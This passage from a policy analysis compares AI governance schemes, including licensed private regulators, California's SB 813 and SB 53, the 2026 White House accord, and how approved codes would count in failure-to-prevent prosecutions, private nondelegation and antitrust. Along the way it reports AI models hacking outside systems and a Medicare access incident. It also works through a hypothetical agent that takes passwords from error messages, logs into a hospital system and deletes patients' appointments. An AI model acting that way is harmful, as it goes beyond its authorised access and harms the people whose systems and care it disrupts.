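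The five-day rule may not have applied to that incident, though, because the agent was a research model and the Act excludes research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. If so, the gap is in the Act, and better drafting of the code could not have closed it. Laws that cover only released products can miss some of the most capable models, which developers use internally before release.

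### Licensing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wanted, and private regulators would work out how to achieve them. For self-driving cars, the required result might be a maximum accident rate. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

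1. The government sets the results that companies must achieve.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods would achieve them.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods.
5. The government checks their results and takes away the licences of those that fail.

The government would approve a private regulator to write the rules, rather than approve each rule. The regulator could pay engineers more than a government agency can, and could change a test within days. It would also be separate from the companies it regulated, unlike an Australian industry association.

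The scheme depends on the government's ability to measure results. Car crashes happen often enough each year for the government to compare one regulator's clients with another's. But counting AI-assisted biological attacks would not show how well a regulator protects against them, because a lenient regulator and a strict one would probably both report zero for years. The government would have to examine the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from the market.

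In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, introduced SB 813, a bill based on similar ideas. Under an early version, the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. To be designated, an organization would have had to submit a plan for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. The designated organizations would have certified AI models and applications.

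Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The attorney general could have revoked a body's designation if, for example, it lost its independence from the industry, its methods became obsolete or a model it had certified caused significant harm.

### Would developers choose the most lenient body?

A hypothetical example shows how the incentives under SB 813 might have worked. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year, and certification would reduce that by $15 million. Two bodies each charge $2 million for certification, but the strict one requires safeguards that cost $12 million a year, while the lenient one requires safeguards that cost only $2 million.

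| | Strict body | Lenient body |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on lawsuits | $15 million | $15 million |
| Cost of safeguards | $12 million | $2 million |
| Fee | $2 million | $2 million |
| Developer's gain | $1 million | $11 million |

The developer chooses the lenient body unless the strict body's certificate is worth at least $10 million more to it, perhaps because customers trust that certificate more. If four out of five developers choose the lenient body, it collects $24 million in fees over a three-year term, while the strict body collects $6 million.

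Even if losing its designation at the very start of the term cost the lenient body all $24 million, the chance of revocation would have to be above 75 per cent to make leniency the less profitable choice. The attorney general is unlikely to revoke designations that often, especially if the first clear sign of trouble is an accident. The strict body would see its rival's income and have good reason to relax its own requirements.

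A minimum standard would help. If the attorney general refused to designate any body that required less than $10 million worth of safeguards, the developer's gain from choosing the lenient body would fall from $10 million to $2 million. Customers' trust might then be enough to persuade the developer to choose the stricter body. However, the attorney general would have to know which safeguards were worth $10 million, and lawyers in a state justice department may find an AI testing plan as hard to judge as eSafety found the industry's codes.

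The way a government pays private regulators also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) using game theory, with companies and regulators gradually copying successful strategies. Paying regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour worked badly, because companies learned to behave safely when regulators were watching closely. That left the regulators with nothing to catch and no reason to invest in better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found, which gives them a reason to look carefully even if all their clients are behaving well. The government would still need to do some public testing to discover what the regulators missed.

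The children's privacy programmes had the same weakness as SB 813. Assigning each developer to a certifying body would remove much of the incentive to shop around, but it would also give the bodies less reason to compete on price and quality.

SB 813 stalled in the state Senate's Appropriations Committee in 2025. That September, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. A developer that breaks its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that nobody has to approve the framework first, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

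### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

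*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes an accord that calls for internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that they work, and a committee of each company's board to review the auditors' reports. One of its aims is to stop AI tools from hacking into other systems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin compares it with the agreements he used to negotiate with foreign investors for the US Treasury. The law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. Martin finds "will" in just one commitment, a promise to meet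 regularly to establish standards and best practices, which also raises antitrust questions.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. By the end of 2026 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

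The White House describes the standards as "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. The companies may agree on common elements when they meet, but the published commitments do not require a shared text. One company's minimum standard could forbid its research agents to use the open internet, while another's could only require logging what its agents did there.

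The commitments name nobody outside the company to approve the standards. The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, helped to set the dates but has not said that it will accept or reject the standards. Its research may also come too late to influence them. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on subjects including "model control and accountability". The work was due within 120 days. If that period began when the charter was adopted, it ends on 12 February, almost two weeks after the companies' standards are due.

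If a developer departs from its own standards, the published commitments don't require anyone to tell the government or the public, and they set no penalty. For example, a manager trying to meet a deadline might waive a standard that limits an agent under test to approved websites. The internal team might object, and the auditor might tell the board committee. The board could then discipline the manager or do nothing.

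The auditor may not find out in time anyway, since, as Stan points out, auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies also remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor to answer a narrow question later.

Ordinary law might still apply in some cases. The Federal Trade Commission took action against TRUSTe for failing to carry out reviews that TRUSTe had promised, and the agency might also act against an AI developer that advertised safety standards it did not follow. But that would punish the developer for misleading people, and developers could avoid the risk by saying little publicly about their standards.

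An internal safety team is useful only if management listens to it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Braithwaite wanted the head of such a team to tell the regulator when management overruled it. The accord sends reports to a board committee instead. This is better than leaving them with the executives, but the directors still answer to shareholders.

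Martin's main objection is that the accord leaves companies' financial incentives unchanged. Safety work takes staff and computing power away from making models more capable, which is what customers pay for. A company will move those resources to safety only if a safety failure would cost it more than falling behind its competitors. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which also lacked explicit sanctions, is a discouraging precedent.

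The accord has the advantage of speed. The companies' standards are due 124 days after the signing, about a third of the shortest time any Australian code took from request to registration. Moving quickly is much easier when nobody outside the company has to agree. The text also suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, which gives Congress a starting point and the companies a mild reason to take their promises seriously. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

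### The schemes compared

The Australian codes are included here for comparison.

| | Who drafts | Who approves | Can the approver amend the text? | Backstop | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian registered codes | Industry associations | eSafety | No | eSafety can write a standard | Every company in that part of the industry |
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs | The Commission and the AI Board | No formal power to rewrite it | The Commission could write common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025 | Signatories; other developers must still obey the Act |
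| Regulatory markets (proposal) | Licensed private regulators | The government, which approves the regulator and not each rule | No | The government can remove a licence | Every company the government regulates in this way |
| SB 813 (early version, not enacted) | Designated private bodies | The attorney general, who approves the body and its plan | No | The attorney general can revoke a designation | Developers that seek certification |
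| SB 53 | Each large developer | Nobody | Not applicable | None for a weak framework | Each large developer, by its own framework |
| White House accord | Each signatory, for its own controls | Nobody outside the company | Not applicable | None, though Congress could legislate | Six companies, without legal force |

The approver cannot rewrite a weak draft in any of these schemes, so the backstop matters a great deal. Europe's backstop was strong on paper, because the Commission could have imposed its own rules on every developer if the chairs had failed. Under SB 53 and the accord, a company that writes a weak standard risks little more than criticism.

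The European code also leaves the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, partly to the companies. Each signatory sets its own limit in a safety framework, which it sends to the AI Office within five working days of finalising it. The AI Office does not have to approve the framework before the developer releases a model. Two developers could therefore test for the same danger, get the same result and make different decisions about release. The AI Office can question the more lenient developer, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it, but only if it shows that the company breached the Act.

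## What weight would following an approved code carry in a criminal case?

Australia is considering a new crime for AI developers that fail to prevent harm. A developer charged with it would probably reply that it had followed a code approved by a regulator. This defence might end the case or hardly matter, depending on the legal effect Parliament gives the code.

Failure-to-prevent offences already exist for other kinds of harm. They make a company guilty when someone or something connected with it causes a specified harm, but the company has a defence if it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent that harm. British prosecutors otherwise usually have to link a crime to someone senior before a court will convict the company, and senior people in a large organisation may know nothing about the crime. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the company can be convicted even if they didn't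 know.

The UK created an offence of this kind for bribery in 2010 and another for tax in the *Criminal Finances Act 2017, Section 45* (2017). If an adviser at a bank criminally helps a customer evade tax, the bank is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures in place at the time, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. RPC, a law firm, compares this with the "adequate procedures" defence for bribery. Australia adopted a similar offence in 2024 for the bribery of foreign officials. Carolino (2026), in *Consultation opens for planned criminal offence for ‘failure to prevent’ modern slavery*, reported that Australia was considering another for modern slavery.

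### Why the defence needs a benchmark

By the time a court decides whether a company's procedures were reasonable, the harm has happened and it is easy to see which precaution would have prevented it. The company had to choose earlier, from many more possible precautions. Both the court and the company therefore need a standard written beforehand to refer to.

General guidance helps only a little. The UK government's *Tackling tax evasion* (2017) sets out six principles, including risk assessment, due diligence and commitment from top management. A bank could accept all six and still not know whether to investigate every customer with a foreign account.

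Court decisions could eventually supply the detail, but they have been slow to arrive. Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025) reported that the tax authority first prosecuted a company for the offence in August 2025. The defendant is the accountancy firm Bennett Verby. Mondaq's *From paper tiger to a real bite* gives a provisional trial date of 27 September 2027, almost ten years after the offence took effect, and an AI developer waiting that long for a judgment would replace its models many times.

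Common industry practice is another possible benchmark, but an American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), shows why it is not enough. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed the broadcast storm warnings. Many other tugs had no receiver either, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable because an adequate receiver was cheap. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care the law requires.

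This was a civil case about negligence, but the reasoning suits any offence that depends on whether someone took reasonable precautions. An industry-drafted code can lag too. Australia's first draft code for social media fell short of what some of the largest companies had already promised. A regulator's approval gives a code more authority than custom has, but only if the regulator examined the code properly.

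### Four effects a code can have

A legislature can choose among four effects for an approved code:

| Effect | If the company followed the code | If the company departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive | Not guilty (a complete defence) | Guilty, even if its own method was safer |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes its precautions were reasonable unless the prosecution proves otherwise | The court assumes they were inadequate unless the company proves otherwise |
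| Something the court must consider | The court has to take this into account, but decides how much it matters | The same |
| Ordinary evidence | The company may rely on it, and the court may give it little weight | The prosecution may rely on it, and the court may give it little weight |

The legal benefit of following a code doesn't have to match the penalty for departing from it. Ofcom's online safety codes, for example, give companies that follow them something close to a complete defence, but don't make it an offence to depart from them. However, the codes mostly protect companies from a regulator's fines, not from criminal prosecution. Signing the EU's code of practice gives a developer less protection than a presumption of compliance would.

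### Workplace safety: departing from the code

British workplace safety law is stricter about departures from a code. Section 16 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 allows the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, to approve codes that it or somebody else has written. The Executive must first consult and obtain a minister's consent.

Under section 17, breaking a code is not an offence in itself, but it can help prosecutors prove that an employer breached the legal duty the code explains. If they prove that the employer departed from a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the related part of their case as proved, unless the employer satisfies the court that it met the duty in some other way.

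Suppose a code recommends a fixed cover over a saw blade, and an employer instead installs a sensor that stops the blade when a hand comes near. After an accident, prosecutors need only show that there was no cover. The employer then has to show that the sensor was good enough to meet the legal duty. Employers can therefore use better methods than the code recommends, but they have to justify them. This is sensible because an employer knows the most about its own method.

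Section 17 has no matching presumption in favour of an employer that followed the code. But the regulator tells employers that following its codes is enough to comply with the law on the specific matters they cover. For example, an employer can rely on a code about saws when it buys a saw, but not when it stores chemicals.

A rule like section 17 would make much more difference to an offence that required prosecutors to prove that a company's precautions were inadequate than to the British tax offence, under which the company already has to prove that its procedures were reasonable.

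Australian workplace safety law gives approved codes a weaker effect. Under section 275 of the model Work Health and Safety Act, a court may use a code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and how to control it. A company can use the code to show that it followed the recommended controls, and prosecutors can use it to show that the hazard was known.

### Money laundering: a code the court must consider

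British money laundering law contains the closest match to an industry-drafted code with a defined role in criminal trials. *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 330* (2002) makes it a crime for people working in banks and other regulated businesses not to report suspected money laundering. Those who had reasonable grounds for suspicion can be guilty even if they suspected nothing. The official *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Commentary on Sections* (2002) calls this a negligence test. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, so employees have good reason to learn what a reasonable person would notice.

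The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, a body made up of financial industry trade associations, writes guidance that the Treasury approves. Under section 330(8), a court trying an accused person "must consider whether he followed any relevant guidance" that the Treasury had approved at the time. The guidance can come from a supervisory authority or from any body that regulates or represents the person's trade or profession.

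Suppose a customer deposits £30,000 in cash at a bank. An employee asks where it came from, as the guidance recommends, and records a plausible answer about selling a car. The money later turns out to have come from drugs. The court must consider that the employee followed the guidance, but it can still convict if, for example, the same customer had sold five cars that month. If the employee asked nothing, the court must consider that too, but it may acquit if the deposit would not have looked suspicious to a reasonable person.

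The words "at the time" protect people from guidance that appeared later. But the court must consider out-of-date guidance, along with everything else, if it still has the Treasury's approval.

Few cases show how much difference this makes. Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS’ decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021) observed that prosecutions for the offence had been rare. The guidance probably has more influence outside criminal courts, since the Financial Conduct Authority also considers it when deciding whether a firm has broken its money laundering rules.

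### Tax evasion: approved guidance without a defined effect

Ministers have also approved industry guidance on the tax offence. *Criminal Finances Act 2017, Section 47* (2017) requires the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, to publish guidance and allows the Chancellor to approve guidance written by others. UK Finance, the banking association, worked with other industry groups to produce *Guidance for the financial services sector on the corporate criminal offences*, which received this approval on 8 January 2018. The offence had taken effect 100 days earlier, so banks had to start complying before the guidance was approved. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Criminal Finances Bill*, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, also has government-endorsed guidance.

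The Chancellor's approval does not cover the examples UK Finance included to illustrate the guidance, although UK Finance discussed them with the tax authority. A compliance officer may find the examples the most useful part of the document, but a bank that copied one could not tell a court that a minister had endorsed it.

Section 47 also makes it easier to bring industry guidance into effect than the government's own. The Chancellor's guidance takes effect only through regulations, which either House of Parliament can annul. An industry document needs only the Chancellor's written approval, on condition that its authors publish it. The section sets no minimum quality for the document, though the Chancellor can withdraw approval by notifying its authors.

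Unlike section 330, section 47 does not specify how courts should treat approved guidance. The guidance therefore seems to be ordinary evidence, but prosecutors might find it awkward to argue that procedures a government minister had endorsed were unreasonable.

### What the Australian review recommended

After the Medicare incident, the Australian government commissioned a rapid review of how it handles such cases. On 10 November 2026 it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider two changes to criminal law, together or separately:

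- criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance";
- a failure-to-prevent offence for a company that is responsible for developing an AI model that engages in harmful conduct, and that "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

The government has therefore agreed only to consider creating an offence. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported ten days later that no changes to criminal law were in force and that more consultation would come before any legislation. The government has not released the full report, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese cited national security as the reason, according to Information Age.

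The weight of an approved code would depend on which of the two options Parliament chose. If serious non-compliance were a crime, the rules would largely define the offence. A developer that obeyed a binding code would face little risk of conviction, but one that flagrantly ignored it could be guilty even if nobody came to harm. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the case would start from harm that had occurred, and the court would use the code to help judge whether the developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

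The wording leaves open who would have to prove whether the developer took reasonable steps. If failing to take them is part of the offence, prosecutors must normally prove that failure beyond reasonable doubt, even though the developer holds most of the evidence about its safeguards. If taking reasonable steps is a defence, as in British tax law, the developer may have to prove it did so. Michael Duffy, a legal academic at Monash University, expects it to be hard to prove fault and to work out whether harms were foreseeable, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. A presumption against developers that departed from a code would help prosecutors prove fault.

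Parliament would also have to define "harmful conduct". The British tax offence requires a person connected with the company to commit a crime first, so existing law already describes the harm. An AI model is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime. Parliament could define harmful conduct as anything that would be an offence if a person did it, such as breaking into a computer system, but that test works badly for crimes that depend on intent.

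Experts disagree about how useful criminal law would be. Bot Mutiny reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants AI company leaders to be criminally liable because the companies are too wealthy for fines to deter them. A failure-to-prevent offence based on the British tax model would not achieve this, because it would punish only the company, and only with a fine. Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, told Dynamic Business that civil penalties would be "much more useful". He compared the choice with workplace safety law, in which unreasonable conduct can lead to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to a criminal charge.

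### A hypothetical case

Suppose Australia creates a failure-to-prevent offence and requires the developer to prove that it took reasonable steps. In March 2028 a regulator approves an industry code for AI agents. The code requires developers to test whether their agents try to break into other systems, to record what the agents do and to block a list of sensitive websites.

In November 2028 researchers report a new hazard. Agents sometimes find passwords in websites' error messages and use them to log in to private systems. A filter that hides passwords from the agent becomes available within weeks. In December a developer's engineers recommend installing it, but a manager postpones the work to avoid delaying a new product. The developer continues to follow the code, which does not mention the problem. In May 2029, 14 months after the code's approval, one of the developer's agents logs in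 to a hospital's computer and deletes patients' appointments.

The likely outcome depends on the code's legal effect and on the strength of the evidence. The last column changes one fact, so that experts are evenly divided on whether the filter was reliable enough to use:

| Effect of following the code | The filter clearly worked | Experts are evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | Not guilty | Not guilty |
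| Rebuttable presumption | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Court must consider it | Probably guilty | Uncertain |
| Ordinary evidence | Probably guilty | Uncertain, with less help from the code |

If following the code were a complete defence, the engineers' recommendation would make no difference. The developer would be acquitted because it did everything in the code, even though it knew about the danger and had an affordable remedy. The result might change if the code also required companies to respond to new hazards, because the developer would then have broken it. But that requirement would bring back the uncertainty that a complete defence is meant to remove, since the court would again have to decide whether the company's response was good enough.

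Under a rebuttable presumption, the court would start by assuming that the developer's steps were reasonable. The prosecution could overcome that assumption with the published research, the filter and the engineers' recommendation. If experts were evenly divided about the filter, the prosecution would probably fail.

If the court only had to consider the code, the developer would still have to prove its case. Compliance would help it on subjects the code covers, such as testing and record-keeping, but not much on passwords in error messages. In the closer case, the court might give the developer the benefit of the doubt for following an approved code, or it might decide that the developer had not proved enough.

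Treating the code as ordinary evidence could easily produce the same result. The main difference is that a court could give the code almost no weight, perhaps because the industry wrote it. If the law required the court to consider the code and the court didn't, the developer would have a stronger ground for appeal.

Now suppose another developer departed from the code by letting its agent visit only a short list of approved websites, which was safer than blocking a list of sensitive ones. One of the approved websites displayed a password, and the same harm followed. If departing from the code were conclusive proof of guilt, this developer would be guilty for using a safer method. Under a presumption like the one in section 17, it could show that its list protected people at least as well as the code's. It would still have to explain why it had not installed the filter.

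### Fair notice and outdated codes

A criminal conviction blames a company as well as costing it money, and it is fair to let companies find out beforehand what the law expects. If a regulator approves a code and prosecutors then charge a developer that followed it, the state seems to have reversed its position after the event. Companies also have less reason to spend money following a code that offers no protection. Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, said AI companies could more easily leave a small market like Australia if they thought it wasn't worth the risk, according to The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026).

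These are good reasons to protect developers from prosecution over the dangers a code covers. They are much weaker for dangers that the code's drafters never considered, because nobody told the developer it could ignore them. Australia's industry associations left the dangers of AI search and AI companions out of their early drafts, and a complete defence would have protected companies from the consequences of their own associations' omissions.

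A complete defence would also give industry more to gain from a weak draft. A lenient code already saves an association's members money on safeguards. If the code also protected them from prosecution, they would gain more from each omission and have a reason to resist the regulator's objections for longer. This is another reason why the Australian government's wish to avoid safe harbours in its new duty of care makes sense.

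Updating the code faster would help but not solve the problem. Even if the regulator had moved as fast as eSafety did on the search code in 2023, a new code on passwords would not have bound developers until about three months after the hospital accident.

A regulator could give notice much faster with a public alert, like the one NERC issued to grid companies about data centres. In December 2028, the regulator could have used an alert to tell developers that the code did not cover passwords in error messages and that following it would no longer protect them on that subject. Developers would have had five months to act. The alert would not need to prescribe the filter, so a developer could still choose a better solution.

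This suggests a rebuttable presumption that applies only to the hazards a code covers and lapses when the regulator issues a warning. It would give developers reasonable certainty on familiar problems, such as how to test for a known type of attack. The presumption could also expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the regulator had reviewed the code. If the regulator lacked the expertise to judge the code, it would be safer to require courts only to consider whether the developer had followed it.

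Any rule that depends on what a developer knew can discourage it from looking for hazards. Managers might prefer engineers not to investigate a hazard if their report could later help convict the company. Parliament could reduce this incentive by also covering dangers that the developer should have known about, as the September draft of the duty of care did.

The same problem affects incident reporting. Recommendation 4 of the rapid review suggests exploring protections for AI developers that disclose incidents and near misses. If prosecutors could use a disclosure to prove that a developer knew about a hazard, the developer might keep quiet. If disclosure gave the developer complete immunity, it could report the hazard and then do nothing about it. Parliament could forbid prosecutors to use the report itself but let them prove with other evidence that the developer knew.

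Santow's comparison with workplace safety offers a way to reduce the conflict between fair notice and accountability. If unreasonable conduct led only to a civil penalty and a criminal conviction required recklessness, a developer that followed an approved code would rarely be convicted over a danger it had not noticed. In the hospital case, a regulator could seek a civil penalty because the developer failed to act on published research. Prosecutors could use the engineers' recommendation as evidence that a manager knew the danger and chose to take the risk.

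## May competitors lawfully write binding rules?

An approved code can help or hurt a developer in court only if the code is lawful. Competitors may generally propose rules for their own industry, but a public official must decide whether to give those rules legal force. In the United States, a law that leaves that decision to a private body may be unconstitutional. Companies that meet to write safety rules may break competition law. If the public did not get a proper chance to comment, a company may be able to challenge the code years later.

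### Who has the last word?

The private nondelegation doctrine, the American rule against giving public power to private bodies, grew out of coal regulation. In 1935 Congress allowed the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with the representatives of more than half its miners, to set maximum working hours for every mine. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting that Congress had given power over a business to private people whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors.

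Congress tried again in 1937. This time boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The producers still had a financial stake in the prices, but the Supreme Court upheld the new law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission's authority.

The main modern dispute is about horseracing. In 2020 Congress authorised a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publishes each proposed rule for comment and has 60 days to decide whether to approve it. Under the original law, the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute and the FTC's own rules. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question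 the Authority's choice.

In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this unconstitutional. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. It took the wording from the law under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law accept this way of making rules, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), a summary of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

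Opponents pointed out that the Authority still wrote the first draft. The Fifth Circuit answered in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026) that the problem had been that the FTC could not second-guess a draft it disagreed with, not that a private body wrote the draft.

### Does the agency need power to edit?

In 2025 the Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises services for people who would otherwise go without. A private company prepares the financial projections that the FCC uses to set the payments. The Court upheld the arrangement for several reasons, which Duncan summarises:

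- the FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget;
- the company makes no policy and has to follow the FCC's directions;
- its projections have no effect until the FCC has had a chance to review and, if necessary, revise them.

The Court said that an agency may ask private parties for recommendations as long as it "retains decision-making power". This is encouraging for industry drafting, but the company in that case was "just doing arithmetic", while an AI safety code would involve many policy choices, such as how much risk of a cyberattack is acceptable. The horseracing rules are a closer comparison because they also involve policy, and the Fifth Circuit concluded that the Court's decision did not change its approval of how the Authority makes them.

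American agencies have had at least three different powers over private drafts:

| What the agency can do | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| It must accept any draft that is consistent with the law | Horseracing rules before the amendment | The Fifth Circuit held this unconstitutional |
| It can reject a draft on policy grounds but cannot rewrite it | Electricity standards overseen by FERC | Probably lawful, but the horseracing cases did not decide it |
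| It can rewrite the rules | Horseracing rules now, and FINRA's rules | Appeals courts have upheld this |

The Fifth Circuit objected that the original horseracing law left the agency at the drafters' mercy. An agency that can reject a draft because it is bad policy does not have that problem. But courts have repeatedly mentioned the power to modify or revise when explaining why they upheld a scheme, so it would be safer for Congress to let the agency edit the code too.

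That safety could have a drawback, because in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, experts have less reason to investigate a problem if someone else can use what they learn to rewrite their proposal. Congress could lessen this effect by requiring the agency to explain its objections and give the industry one chance to revise the proposal before the agency changes it. The agency would still make the final decision, but the drafters would have some assurance that it would not casually discard their work.

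### Private enforcement is riskier than private drafting

The horseracing Authority can also investigate people, demand their records, fine them and sue them. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that these powers were unconstitutional because the Authority could use them without the FTC's approval. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but the penalty normally takes effect in the meantime.

Duncan gives the example of a vet who forgot to remove two buckets of a newly banned substance from his trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer two weeks after the ban began. No one accused him of trying to use the substance on a horse, but the Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An official could review the case only after the search and the fine.

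The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, disagrees, and in December 2025 it upheld the law as constitutional for the second time. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision" and does not have the final say on making or enforcing rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). He also thought the FTC could use its rulemaking power to restrain the Authority's investigations. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency cannot use its own rules to take back powers Congress has given to someone else.

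The Supreme Court may have to settle the disagreement. FBT Gibbons reported that by July 2026 the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Court to hear their case, and the Authority planned to appeal the Fifth Circuit's decision. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the Authority can still enforce its rules in most of the region.

FINRA is in a stronger position because the SEC has more control over it. The SEC can investigate stockbrokers itself, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules and remove FINRA's directors for cause. Courts have upheld FINRA's role since the 1950s, but the Fifth Circuit noted that the older cases it examined did not consider whether a private body may enforce the law, and it expressed no view on that question. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the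 SEC had reviewed the decision.

An American version of the Australian online safety codes would avoid much of this trouble if a public agency enforced the codes that industry wrote, as eSafety does in Australia. The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed would be more open to legal challenge if Congress created them, because they would both write and apply rules. Congress could protect such a scheme by requiring a public agency to approve investigations and penalties before they take effect, but the scheme would lose some of the speed it is meant to provide.

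Opponents of the horseracing law also argued that it was unfair to let people regulate their competitors. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument, partly because the law bars people with a financial interest in the racehorses from the Authority's board. An association of AI developers could not easily adopt the same rule, because the people who know its members' models best usually work for those members. So it would be especially important for a public agency to decide what goes into the final code.

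### When a safety rule restricts competition

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Writing a code involves competitors meeting and agreeing on how they will all behave, so a lot depends on what they agree. Suppose several AI developers are considering three rules:

- Every developer must test a new model for hacking ability before releasing it.
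- No developer may release more than one new model a year.
- Every developer must use a testing company that accepts only the association's members as customers.

All three rules might appear in a document about safety. The first could delay a dangerous model, but each developer can still release a safe one as soon as it is ready. The second restricts output, because customers have to wait for better models even if those models are safe. The third could shut out a new competitor that tests its models just as carefully.

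A case similar to the third rule arose in the American building industry. A private association, whose electrical code many governments adopted as law, was considering whether to allow plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wiring. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, which lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to the steel conduit makers. Companies have wide freedom to lobby a government, but this did not cover rigging a private association's vote, even though governments often copied its code.

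### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development and improving safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

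The subscribers argue that an agreement to make slower progress "than competition would otherwise produce" makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers would not object if each company decided on its own to slow down, and that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

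To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that they liked the same idea. Public posts on a single day suggest an agreement, but they may not commit anyone to anything. An agreement would be much easier to prove if the companies had signed a code. The White House accord creates a similar risk, because no statute shields what its signatories decide when they meet to set standards.

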